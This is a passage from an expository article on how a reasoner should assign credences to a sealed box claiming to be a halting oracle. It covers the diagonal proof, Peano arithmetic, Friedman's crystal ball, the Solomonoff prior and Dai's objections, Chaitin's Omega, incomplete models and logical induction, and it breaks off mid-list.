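# Believing a halting oracle: credences for sources that claim to answer uncomputable questions

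## The halting problem and a device that claims to solve it

The halting problem is the task of determining whether any given computer program, on any given input, eventually stops or runs for ever. Some programs stop at once, some clearly loop for ever, and for many others nobody knows. Logicians proved in the twentieth century that no program can solve this problem in every case. A *halting claim* is a statement that a given program, on a given input, eventually stops or never stops. A *halting oracle* is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any halting claim is true.

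Since the 1950s logicians have occasionally imagined being given such a device, or something that passes for one, usually in the form of a sealed box. The owner enters a program, and the box answers "halts" or "does not halt". Every answer that anyone manages to check turns out to be right. No ordinary computer can do what the box supposedly does, and the owner has only limited time and memory in which to test it. How strongly should the owner believe its answers, and how strongly the claim that it is an oracle? A neutral word for such a box is *source*, which covers anything that answers halting claims, whether or not it is a true oracle.

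### Programs and the diagonal proof

A program here is a finite list of instructions for an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The standard model is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Its head moves along a tape of squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) sets out a version in which each instruction is a quadruple listing the machine's current state, the symbol under the head, an operation (write a symbol, or move one square left or right) and the next state. The machine halts when no instruction applies to its current state and symbol. The number of quadruples is a rough measure of a program's length.

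Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give this version of the usual proof that no program solves the halting problem.

1. Suppose that a program D takes any program and any input and always returns the right verdict on whether the one halts on the other.
2. Write a new program q that contains D as a subroutine. Given the text of a program p, q uses D to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
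3. If D's verdict is "halts", q enters an endless loop. If D's verdict is "does not halt", q stops immediately.
4. Run q on its own text. It halts exactly when D's verdict is that it does not, so D is wrong about q, which contradicts the first step.

This is a diagonal argument, related to Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite binary sequence. It also shows how to construct a question that a given program gets wrong. If a program D always returns a verdict, anyone who has its code can write the corresponding q, and D's verdict on q will be wrong. The mistake is easy to demonstrate, since q either stops or enters an obvious loop as soon as D has finished. With a sealed box, nobody has the code needed to work out which question to ask.

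Textbooks commonly credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the phrase "halting problem" nor the self-referential argument appears there, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He did prove that no program can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 textbook. Martin Davis named the problem in a 1958 textbook, which also contains the first known hint of the sealed box.

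### Why "it halts" is easier to confirm than "it never halts"

Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, and the finished run is a finite record that anyone can check. Running a program that never halts cannot confirm that it never halts, because the run so far never rules out the program stopping at the next step. *Hypercomputation*, Ord's survey of machines more powerful than Turing's, describes the halting function as *semi-computable* for this reason. A machine can simulate any program and output 1 if it stops, but if the program runs forever, the simulation does too.

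The difference shows in the logical form of the two claims. Write T(p, x, t) for "program p on input x has stopped by step t", which a computer can check for any particular t. Then

- "p halts on x" means that T(p, x, t) holds for *some* t, and one example establishes it;
- "p never halts on x" means that T(p, x, t) fails for *every* t, and only a proof can cover infinitely many cases.

It is sometimes easy to prove that a program will never halt. As Hamkins and Nenu note, a machine that returns to the same configuration will repeat itself for ever, and an observer can recognise this when it happens. The hard cases are programs that run for ever without repeating. Consider a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, the program works through larger and larger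 numbers without ever repeating a configuration. One correct verdict from a halting oracle would settle the conjecture. Such programs can be short. In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) cite a size of 3,484 bits for Goldbach's conjecture, on one particular universal computer, and 7,780 bits for the Riemann hypothesis.

A reasoner with limited time cannot always confirm even a true claim that a program halts. If some program could calculate, for every program p and input x, a number of steps by which p must have stopped if it ever stops, then running p on x for that many steps would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no computable limit on how long a halting program may take, and some short programs halt only after more steps than any physical computer could run. Similarly, Leitsch and colleagues prove that for an undecidable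 problem of this kind, no computable function of a claim's length limits how long its shortest proof may be.

Some mistakes are also easier to detect than others. If a source wrongly says that a program never halts, running the program for long enough will expose the error. If it wrongly says that a program halts, only a proof that the program never halts can expose the error, because a finite run can't rule out that the program will halt later. Such a proof may not exist in the theory one is working in.

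### Peano arithmetic and the search for a contradiction

*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A theory is *consistent* if no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, follows from its axioms.

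PA proves every true claim that a program halts because, as Hamkins and Nenu explain, one can encode the whole finite run as a number and verify within PA that each step follows from the one before. So if PA is consistent, it never proves that a halting program runs forever, since it would then prove both a statement and its negation.

There is no matching guarantee for non-halting. Assume that PA is consistent. If it also proved every true claim of non-halting, a computer could decide whether any program p halts by alternating between running p one more step and checking the next possible PA proof. Eventually, either p would stop or the computer would find a proof that it never stops. This would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do, so some programs never halt even though PA cannot prove it.

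One such program goes through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a valid PA proof of 0 = 1, and stops if it finds one. The program halts if and only if PA is inconsistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does.

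ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, is stronger than PA. It proves that PA is consistent and therefore that the program searching for a contradiction in PA never halts. Almost all mathematicians accept this conclusion. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the corresponding program for ZFC never halts. A source that answered "halts" for the PA program would almost certainly be wrong, but running the program would never show the error, and neither would a proof in PA if PA is consistent.

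### Why the diagonal proof does not refute the box

The diagonal proof alone does not show that the box is a fraud. Cotogno and Svozil have both argued that such a proof rules out any halting oracle. Ord and Kieu reply in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its *own* diagonal function, the one that does the opposite of what each machine does on its own code.

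The halting oracle considered here gives verdicts on ordinary Turing machines. A Turing machine's instructions let it read, write and move along its tape, but not consult the box. The program q needs the decider as a subroutine, so when the decider is the box, q is not an ordinary program and the owner has no way to enter it. The owner could carry out q's steps by hand, asking the box for a verdict and then looping forever if the verdict is "halts" or stopping if it is "runs forever". But the owner and the box together form a more powerful system than a Turing machine, and the box is only claimed to give verdicts on Turing machines.

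Ord and Kieu draw a parallel with a smaller class of functions, the primitive recursive functions. These are, roughly, the functions a computer can calculate using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance. If they are listed as ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, the function h(x) = ψₓ(x) + 1 differs from every function on the list, so it is not primitive recursive. An ordinary Turing machine can compute h, and nobody concludes from this that Turing machines are contradictory.

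In work published in 1939, Turing introduced the idea of an oracle that performs an uncomputable operation "as if by magic", as the encyclopedia article *Alan Turing* puts it, and he studied machines that could consult it. Such a machine still cannot solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind. The article objects to treating the oracle as a black-box component alongside a computer's elementary operations, which seems fair as a comment on Turing's mathematics. The thought experiment treats it that way deliberately, to ask what someone should think if such a component turned up. Such a component is logically possible, whether or not physics allows it.

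### From extraterrestrial visitors to alien black boxes

In his 1958 textbook, Davis wondered how anyone could rule out one day being presented, "perhaps by some extraterrestrial visitors", with a complex device that computes a non-computable function (quoted by Leitsch and colleagues).

Forty years later the question came up on the Foundations of Mathematics (FOM) mailing list, in a discussion of Church's thesis, the claim that Turing machines capture everything that people informally mean by an algorithm. Davis denied that any discovery in physics could affect the thesis. In *Effective and feasible computability (reply to Davis)* (1998), Joe Shipman asked him whether any circumstances would make him give it up, and whether he thought of a halting oracle as something like a perpetual motion machine, which known physical law rules out. Anatoly Vorobey then asked how you would prove that a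 physical device you suspect of being a halting oracle is always right.

Shipman (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, offered two ways to justify believing that a device computes the halting function. The first is to have a well-tested physical theory which implies that it does. The second is to rely on the device's record of always answering, never returning "no halt" for a machine that halts, and never returning "halt" for a machine that provably does not. Shipman conceded that the record would not fully satisfy anyone without some explanation of how the device worked, which leads back to the first way.

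Neither convinced Vorobey (1998), who replied in the thread *Church-Turing hypothesis*. He argued that a mathematician would not accept a proof that rests on current physics, because current physics may be wrong. He added that, for practical purposes, the device is indistinguishable from a very clever ordinary program whose workings are unknown. He imagined giving Cauchy, the nineteenth-century mathematician, a modern computer in a box he could not open. Cauchy might devise theories about why its answers kept coming out right, but he would hardly count them as a proof that they always would. Kanovei (1998), in the same thread, instead distinguished cases by whether mathematicians have a full description of the device. If they do, they can try to prove a theorem about it. If they do not, the device is a matter for natural science, including the question of whether it is a fake made by extraterrestrials.

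Vorobey also held that the oracle claim cannot be falsified, which seems too strong. If the box outputs "does not halt" for a program that later halts, the claim is refuted. Leitsch and colleagues likewise accept that a finite set of problems with known solutions can refute a claimed hypercomputer, though not verify one. But Vorobey is partly right, because a tester may find no evidence against a wrong answer of "halts".

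The logician Harvey Friedman returned to the subject with a more practical aim in *A Newtonian computing design* (2004). He asked whether any Turing machine of at most 100 quadruples could be converted into a starting arrangement of at most 100 particles moving under Newtonian gravity. Two particles should collide in less than one unit of time if the machine halts, and none should collide in less than two units if it never halts. He thought the mathematics would be "awesomely difficult", if anyone could do it at all. Chow (2004), in *Re: A Newtonian computing design*, considered a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and objected that trusting the particles would mean trusting Newton's laws in regions that people cannot measure.

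Friedman's answer (2004), under the same title, was partly a challenge to logicians. He asked for a machine of at most 100 quadruples and a proof in PA that the machine never halts if and only if ZFC plus the axiom that a measurable cardinal exists is consistent. A measurable cardinal is a very large infinite number whose existence ZFC alone cannot prove. Friedman was confident that he could do it with a few hundred quadruples.

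Ten days later, in *Crystal Ball Theory* (2004), Friedman replaced the particles with a story in which someone finds a crystal ball in the Nevada desert, with a keyboard and a message from "Hyperaliens". Any attempt to break the ball's lead shield destroys the contents. The finder types in a Turing machine of at most 100 quadruples, and within a few moments the screen shows whether that machine halts on an empty tape. The makers guarantee the first 1,000 answers and say they are working on a model that will take 200 quadruples. Friedman first asked how to test whether the ball is legitimate, and what theory such tests would rest on.

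The limit of 100 quadruples matters because only finitely many machines are that short, apart from differences in how states and symbols are named. A finite table could therefore give every answer the ball is supposed to give, and an ordinary computer with enough memory could store it. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out such a table, though nobody knows how to compile one. This makes the ball a *length-limited source*, one that is correct for programs up to some length, with no guarantee for longer ones. Friedman called it a "weak 'hyper' computer" in *Weak "hyper" computers* (2004), and asked how its owners might become virtually certain that they had one.

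In *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005), an alien civilisation announces that some physical laws are uncomputable and that it manufactures oracles for the full halting problem. Each oracle is a box that takes one query an hour. The aliens supply one free sample, offer more at a reasonable price and forbid anyone to look inside. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. The sale fails because the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud assigns halting oracles a prior probability of zero and so attributes all the test results to chance.

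### Believing the answer and believing the oracle

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences about the weather reflect missing information about the world, but a program and its input already determine whether the program halts, and a person who has the full text of both may still not know. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. For example, Leitsch and colleagues note that nobody can presently verify that the digit of Euler's number *e* at position 10^(10^(10^10)) is a 5. Arithmetic determines the digit, but a credence of about one in ten that it is a 5 seems sensible.

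The ordinary axioms of probability require anyone who is certain of some premises to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. Since Peano arithmetic (PA) proves every true claim that a program halts, a person certain of PA would need credence 1 in each of those claims before running any of the programs, which is impossible for a reasoner with limited time.

For the owner of the box there are two things to have credences about. One is whether a particular verdict is right; the other is whether the box is a halting oracle. Write A for the first and O for the second. A true oracle is never wrong, so O implies A, and

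P(A) = P(O) + P(A | not O) × (1 − P(O)).

Credence in the verdict can therefore never be lower than credence that the box is an oracle, but it can be far higher. For example, if the owner gives O a credence of 0.001 and thinks a box that is not an oracle would still be right about this program with probability 0.95, then P(A) is just over 0.95. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the box is not an oracle.

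Evidence can also affect P(O) and P(A) differently. A single proven error reduces P(O) to zero, but after thousands of correct answers it may barely change the probability that the next one is correct. Vorobey and Shipman were arguing about O, while Friedman mostly wanted A for a few short machines whose behaviour would show whether strong axioms of set theory are consistent. A ball containing only a correct table would have served him just as well.

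## What the source might be, and what prior weight a true oracle can get

If the box is not a halting oracle, it is some other device that has passed every test so far, and how far the owner should trust its next answer depends largely on which one. The table lists the main candidates and the mistakes each can make. Its entries hold for formal theories that are consistent and include Peano arithmetic (PA), and such theories prove every true claim that a program halts.

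| Kind of source | How it answers | Wrong "halts" | Wrong "does not halt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Reads the answer from a finite stored list | If the list has a mistake, or the program is not on it | The same |
| Length-limited | Is right for all programs up to some length and unreliable beyond it | Only for longer programs | Only for longer programs |
| Time-limited | Runs the program for a fixed number of steps and says "does not halt" if it has not stopped | Never | If the program stops after the limit |
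| Proof-searching, with "does not halt" as default | Looks for a proof up to some length in a formal theory | Only if the theory proves a false halting claim | If the program halts but the proof is too long |
| Proof-searching, with "halts" as default | The same | If the program never halts and the theory has no short proof of this | Never |
| Theory-consistent | Gives answers that, taken together, never contradict a formal theory | For some programs that never halt, where the theory cannot prove it | Never |

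These categories overlap. Friedman's crystal ball, for example, could be both length-limited and a lookup table. An engineer without exotic physics would probably combine a time-limited source with a proof-searching one. The combined source would run the program for a while, look for a proof that it never stops, and guess if neither gives an answer.

A time-limited source is hard to catch. It is right about every program that never halts. If its step limit is far beyond what the owner's computers can run, it is also right about every halting program that the owner can run to the end. Only a program that provably halts, but takes more steps than the source's limit, would expose it.

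A source that searches for proofs is only as reliable as the theory it uses, and even a consistent theory can prove false halting claims. If PA is consistent, so is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. This second theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA halts, though it never does.

A theory-consistent source could make the same mistake about that program. No ordinary program can be a theory-consistent source for every halting claim, so anyone who takes this rival explanation seriously has accepted that the box does something no computer can do.

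Luck is a candidate too, though a poor one. A device that tossed a fair coin for each answer would pass 100 tests with probability 2^(−100).

### The Solomonoff prior

To compare the candidates, the owner needs a *prior*, the credences a reasoner has before seeing the evidence. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

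In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to suit any prediction problem, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the modern definition. Code everything the reasoner observes as one long string of 0s and 1s. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it random coin flips as its input. The Solomonoff prior M gives a finite string x the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

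M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over every input p that makes the output begin with x and has no shorter initial part that does so, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A 20-bit program contributes 2^(−20), about one in a million, and each extra bit halves the contribution.

Equivalently, M is a weighted average of predictors. Each predictor v is a computable rule that gives a probability to the next bit, given the bits so far. Its weight is about 2^(−K(v)), where K(v) is the length in bits of the shortest program for v. Strictly, the average also has to include rules whose probabilities add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing bits and no computer can filter them all out.

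None of these predictors computes the true oracle. Suppose the observations are the oracle's answers for a list of all programs, in order, with 1 for "halts" and 0 for "does not halt". If some computable v gave every correct answer a probability above 1/2 from some point on, a program could solve the halting problem by storing the finitely many answers before that point and then always choosing the answer with the higher probability under v. So every computable predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less infinitely often. Each time, the probability it gives to the whole run of correct answers falls by at least half, so that probability tends to zero. M also gives the complete infinite sequence probability zero, although it gives every finite initial part a positive probability.

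### Dai's objection and Berry's paradox

The AI in Dai's 2005 story uses a prior of this kind, so no test could persuade it that the box is an oracle. Dai considered this a fault in the prior, because people would stop rejecting uncomputable phenomena if they saw enough evidence.

An obvious repair is to base the prior on a more powerful computer, such as a Turing machine that can consult a halting oracle. The claim that the box is a halting oracle then gets positive weight. But this moves the problem up a level, as Dai put it, because such machines cannot solve their own halting problem, and the new prior gives zero weight to a box that can.

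Dai had earlier suggested measuring complexity in the language of set theory. Each description of length l, in an alphabet of n symbols, would add n^(−l) to the weight of the object it describes. A halting oracle has a short description in set theory, so it would get a non-negligible weight. But a device that can decide the truth of any statement of set theory has no finite description in set theory, so its weight would be zero. Dai thought such a device should be treated as very unlikely but not impossible.

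Dai (2009) generalised the argument in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Berry's paradox concerns "the smallest integer not definable in under a given number of words", a phrase that itself seems to define the integer in a few words. Take any probability distribution P, and let x be the first object in some fixed order whose probability under P is less than 1/3^^^3. (In Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high.) This definition of x is short, so a prior that favours things with short descriptions should not give x such a tiny probability. P does, so P is not a universal prior, and the same argument applies to any choice of P.

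Abram Demski, whose own post on universal priors had prompted the thread, asked whether the argument depends on description length being the only thing that determines probability. Dai replied with a version that does not. One distribution *dominates* another if it never gives anything less than some fixed fraction of the probability that the other does. Given P, define P′ by

- P′(x) = 1/3^n, if x is the first object with P(x) < 1/3^^^n;
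- P′(x) = c·P(x) otherwise, with c chosen to make the total 1.

The ratio of P′ to P then grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′. But anyone who can define P can define P′ in a language at most one level richer, by which Dai meant a language that can also express which sentences of the first language are true.

This does not make the Solomonoff prior contradictory. The first object with a tiny probability under M has a short description but no short program, because no program can compute M. But the argument seems to show that any definable prior can be improved on. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai (2010) drew the harsher conclusion that a reasoner built to maximise expected utility with a prior based on Turing machines could never realise that the prior is wrong.

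In the 2005 story, the artificial intelligence attributes the box's record to pure chance. This is wrong, because a reasoner with the Solomonoff prior would not. The prior gives positive weight to sources with enormous time limits, proof-searching sources, and tables that someone has filled in correctly. Any of these explains a long run of correct answers far better than luck does.

### Yudkowsky's reply

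Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, denied that the Solomonoff prior assumes a computable universe. In his view, the aim is to predict as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, including computable reasoning about things believed to be uncomputable. A mathematician who believes in halting oracles is presumably still a computable reasoner, so the prior's mixture includes the mathematician's way of making predictions.

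The mathematics is short. M is a sum in which v appears with weight 2^(−K(v)), and no term is negative, so for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(v)) · v(x),

apart from a constant factor that depends on the universal computer. A standard way to score a predictor is *log loss*. If it gave probability q to the bit that came up, it loses −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4. The losses over a whole string x add up to −log₂ v(x) for v, and to −log₂ M(x) for M. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

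loss of M on x ≤ loss of v on x + K(v).

If the mathematician's method fits in a program of 10,000 bits, M's total loss never exceeds the mathematician's by more than about 10,000 bits, however long the experiment runs. The proof doesn't depend on where x came from, so the bound holds even if x is uncomputable. Sterkenburg proves that for mixtures in general, the extra loss relative to v is at most −log w(v), where w(v) is the weight of v.

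Dai accepted that a computable human could not beat M at this game, but wondered about a human who had acquired a hypercomputer. If the box's answers are among the observations, every predictor in the mixture can use them too, so the bound still covers an owner who consults the box and then predicts by a computable method.

Although M gives the oracle zero weight, it would still predict nearly all of the oracle's answers correctly. The number of programs that halt among the first 2^20 on the list, a little over a million, takes about 20 bits to write down. A program that contains this number can run all the others in parallel until that many have halted, and then mark the rest as never halting. This program is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, and it reproduces all million answers with a description of about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead for the instructions. M's total loss over the million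 answers cannot be more than roughly the length of that description. M loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do this only about 20 times, plus at most once more for each bit of overhead.

This is little help to an owner with limited time. The program with the 20-bit number may need to run longer than any physical computer could, and no computer can calculate M.

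Demski pointed out that some uncomputable distributions dominate the Solomonoff prior itself, so the bound alone does not single it out as the prior to use. A loss bound also does not guarantee good decisions. In the same thread, Dai constructed betting games in which a simple computable player does better than one who uses M.

### The Busy Beaver sequence

In 2008, Dai thought of an example in which a human seems to beat the Solomonoff prior at plain prediction. Let BB(n), the *busy beaver* number, be the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes from a blank tape. BB grows faster than any computable function. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, with the number of states doubling each time. Dai argued that after a long run of ones, the Solomonoff predictor gives too low a probability to a zero. A mathematician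 who recognises the pattern knows that another zero must come.

Yudkowsky was not convinced that the game was fair. Much depends on which question the two players have to answer. Suppose that they only have to predict the next symbol, and that the mathematician is computable and coherent. To remain certain that a 0 will eventually come, the mathematician has to keep giving it some probability at every step. One rule that works is to give the t-th symbol of a run a probability of 1/(t + 1) of being 0. The probability that the first L symbols are all 1s is then

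1/2 × 2/3 × … × L/(L + 1) = 1/(L + 1),

which shrinks to zero as L grows, so a 0 is certain to come sooner or later. The price of this certainty is a loss of about 2 log₂ L bits by the end of a run of length L. For L = BB(128), even that logarithm is far too large to write out in digits. M's loss on the same run is at most about the length of a description of BB(128), and the table of instructions for the record-holding machine will do for that. With 128 states, it takes roughly 2,300 bits. So M predicts the next symbol incomparably better than this mathematician.

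The result reverses if we ask whether there will *ever* be another 0. As a run of 1s goes on, the hypothesis that the 1s continue forever keeps its weight, while the total weight of the hypotheses that predict another 0 shrinks towards zero. The busy beaver runs are so long that, before the end of each long run, M is almost certain that no 0 will ever appear again. M is wrong each time, while the mathematician is right.

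The claim that another 0 will come is a halting claim, since it says that a certain process eventually stops. M can assign excellent credences to every step of a process and bad ones to whether it ends, and Yudkowsky's bound covers only the credences about steps.

Dai noticed that the predictor also makes the opposite mistake. Soon after a 0, it gives too much probability to another 0 at positions that are easy to describe from the sequence so far, such as twice the length of the last run. A human who knows how fast BB grows would rule these positions out.

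### A sheet of paper from the aliens

Suppose the aliens sell a sheet of paper instead of a box. The sheet lists what they claim are the first 1,000 binary digits of Chaitin's Omega. Omega is the probability that a universal computer halts when its program consists of random coin flips, on the convention that no valid program is the beginning of another. In symbols, Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt.

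The first n digits of Omega determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To find out which ones do, one runs all programs in parallel, adding 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts, until the total reaches the number formed by those n digits. Any program of at most n bits that halted later would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Omega, so the remaining programs of up to n bits never halt. A genuine sheet would thus be a length-limited source for programs of up to 1,000 bits, although reading an answer off it could take an unimaginable amount of time. According to a passage quoted in *omega device*, a few thousand digits on a small piece of paper would answer more mathematical questions than anyone could write down in the entire universe.

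Human mathematicians might verify the first few digits by settling whether each very short program halts, and then a few more over the following generations. If 30 verified digits all agreed with the sheet, most people would expect the next one to agree too. The Solomonoff prior, M, can also come to expect this, even though Omega is *algorithmically random*, meaning that no program much shorter than n bits can print its first n digits. Omega's randomness does not force M to keep giving the next digit a probability of about 50 per cent as the matches accumulate.

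That would be true if the verified digits were the only observations. But the reasoner has also read the sheet, so the observations are the 1,000 digits on the sheet followed by the verified ones. Predicting a verified digit now requires only copying the one in the same place on the sheet, which is a very simple thing for a program to do. Compare two hypotheses:

- *Coin*: the digits on the sheet are coin flips, and so are the verified digits.
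- *Copy*: the digits on the sheet are coin flips, and each verified digit is the same as the one on the sheet.

Copy and Coin both give the sheet itself a probability of 2^(−1,000), so that factor cancels when we compare them. Suppose the copying rule takes 20 more bits to write, so the prior odds of Copy to Coin are 2^(−20) to 1. Copy gives each match a probability of 1 and Coin gives it 1/2, so every match doubles the odds. After m matches they are 2^(m − 20) to 1, which makes them even after 20 matches and 1,024 to 1 after 30. If these were the only two hypotheses, the next digit after those 30 matches would agree with the sheet with probability 0.9995.

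Expecting the next digit to match is a weaker belief than expecting the whole sheet to be right. Other hypotheses say that the sheet is right up to digit k and that the verified digits after that are coin flips. Suppose each of these takes 15 more bits to specify than Copy, 10 to name k and 5 for the extra instruction. After 30 matches, 970 of them remain, for k from 30 to 999, with a combined weight of 970 × 2^(−15), or about 3 per cent, of Copy's. The credence that all 1,000 digits would match is then about 97 per cent. These bit counts are only illustrative, but they show how a length-limited source and a source that is right throughout can be weighed by the same rule.

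*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary Solomonoff prior, M, can fail to learn that every second bit copies the one before it. Their counterexample uses M's predictions to choose the bits in between. A version of M rescaled so that its probabilities always add to 1 does learn the rule. This failure does not seem to affect the sheet, because Omega's digits are random and no other hypothesis can gain much by predicting them better than a coin would.

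A more serious limitation is that M can't represent whether a digit is right if nobody will ever check it. M is a distribution over strings of observations. It can give a probability to a future check of digit 900 coming out in the sheet's favour, but without such a check, nothing in the observations corresponds to the digit being right. The same problem arises if the box wrongly answers "halts" for the program that searches for a contradiction in PA. The mixture may well contain a program that simulates a mathematician with firm views on these questions, but that program gains or loses weight only by how well it predicts observations, whether or not the mathematician's views are true.

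### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Both the sheet and the busy beaver sequence involve beliefs that do not give a complete set of predictions. In the 2009 thread, Dai suggested that a reasoner might assign probability 1/BB(100) to the next symbol being 0 without being able to calculate that number, and still be able to prove that one bet is better than another. Demski thought such beliefs should be called "incompletely specified" distributions, about which the reasoner's logic can prove some facts but not others.

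*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) develops a related formal theory. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible observation, but an *incomplete model* constrains only some features of the observations. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, so any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. One example is the rule that every second bit copies the one before it. The set contains every distribution that obeys this rule, even if the other bits are uncomputable or chosen by an adversary who knows the forecasts.

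Kosoy's main theorem is that, for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecasting method that learns any true model on the list. If the true distribution belongs to one of the models, then with probability 1 the forecasts get closer and closer to that model. The proof uses an imaginary betting market. Each model has gamblers who make only bets that would be profitable if the model were true, and the forecaster sets prices at which the gamblers as a group cannot make a net profit. Each gambler can then win only a limited amount, so the prices must come to agree with any true model. The guarantee is for forecasts over a limited period ahead, of a length chosen in advance.

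Kosoy does not discuss halting oracles, but the theory fits the box well. In one possible model, the box's answers never conflict with a program that someone has watched stop or a PA proof that someone has found. A computer can recognise such a conflict as soon as it occurs, so the rule has a short description, even though no program can work out what the box's answers will be. If the model is on the list and is true, the forecaster comes to expect no such conflicts. This requires neither a hypothesis that computes the halting function nor a stronger kind of computer for the forecaster.

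Kusum shows how quickly a forecaster can learn such rules, using a predictor that consults a *reflective oracle*. This is a device that answers questions about the likely output of programs that can consult the same device, and it avoids the diagonal contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. Suppose that a rule confines the probability of each next bit to some range. If K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule, and d is the distance between a forecast and the permitted range, then

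expected total of d² over all forecasts ≤ (K + C) · (ln 2)/2,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. A simple rule therefore allows only a limited amount of error in total, even if nothing computable generates the rest of the data.

The weakness of this approach, for the owner of the box, is that a theory-consistent source for PA also satisfies the model. The forecaster learns only that the box is never caught in an error, not that it is always right. Even if this difference has no observable consequences, I think a reasoner in general still needs a credence about it. People have reasons for believing that the search for a contradiction in PA never ends, and those reasons bear on whether a box that answers that it does end is an oracle.

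### Where this leaves the prior

Sterkenburg's scepticism about the whole idea of a universal prior stems from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, because calculating the predictor's probabilities and choosing, at each step, a bit to which it gives 1/2 or less produces a computable sequence that it never learns. The Solomonoff prior avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable. A computer can produce a series of approximations to its predictions that eventually converge, but it cannot determine at any stage how close they are. Allowing predictors that can only be approximated in this way does not help, because the same construction works again with a halting oracle, and again at every higher level. This result supports Dai's complaint that stronger machines only move the problem up a level.

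The weights are also less objective than they look, because program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer. Sterkenburg points out that the ratio between the probabilities two such computers assign to any particular string can be anything. The copying rule that took 20 bits above might take 2 bits on one machine and 2,000 on another. Defenders of the prior reply that the choice stops mattering with enough data, and that real reasoners can use computable approximations. Sterkenburg cites an argument by Neth that these two replies conflict, because two computable approximations may never come to agree. Sterkenburg advises accepting that every usable method of learning rests on restrictive assumptions, and thinking hard about what they are.

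The zero in Dai's story comes from requiring every hypothesis to compute its own predictions, and the owner need not accept that requirement. The owner can treat "this box is a halting oracle" as a hypothesis, give it a credence of one in a million or one in a billion, and work out some of what follows from it, such as that the box will never fail a check. The credence has to be based on other considerations, such as what physics allows and how far the owner trusts whoever supplied the box. This prior matters more than priors usually do. A long run of successful checks can make it very unlikely that the box is guessing, but a true oracle and a theory-consistent source would both pass every check, so the checks can't change the odds between those two.

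## Odds on a single machine before the source is asked

Before typing a program into the box, the owner can estimate the odds that the program halts by reading the code, running it for a while, or comparing it with similar programs. These odds affect how much evidence the box's answer provides. If the owner already gave "halts" a credence of 0.99, a correct answer of "halts" does little to show that the box is special, because a well-informed guesser would have said the same. A correct answer to which the owner gave a credence of only 0.01 is much stronger evidence.

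### Why coherence asks too much

Credences are *coherent* if they obey the axioms of probability. A coherent reasoner who is certain of PA must therefore be certain of everything PA proves, including the output of every computation that halts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, the reasoner must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2.

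No program can calculate coherent probabilities that give PA's axioms probability 1, however long it runs. If one could, another program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept each sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given everything accepted so far. The accepted sentences would never contradict PA or one another, and they would settle every question in arithmetic. The incompleteness theorems rule out any such program.

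The traditional argument for coherence, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that it protects a person against *Dutch books*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the person considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. But the bookmaker in this argument may use any logical fact, however hard it is to discover. Someone who offers even odds on whether a program halts will lose to a bookmaker who has spent a year running it, and this hardly shows that the odds were unreasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but limit the bookmaker's computing time.

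### A market in mathematical claims

A *logical inductor* is a computable process that assigns and revises probabilities for mathematical sentences so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit it without limit. It works like a stock market that opens once a day.

1. A *deductive process* publishes a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws any. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. A program must be able to produce these lists.
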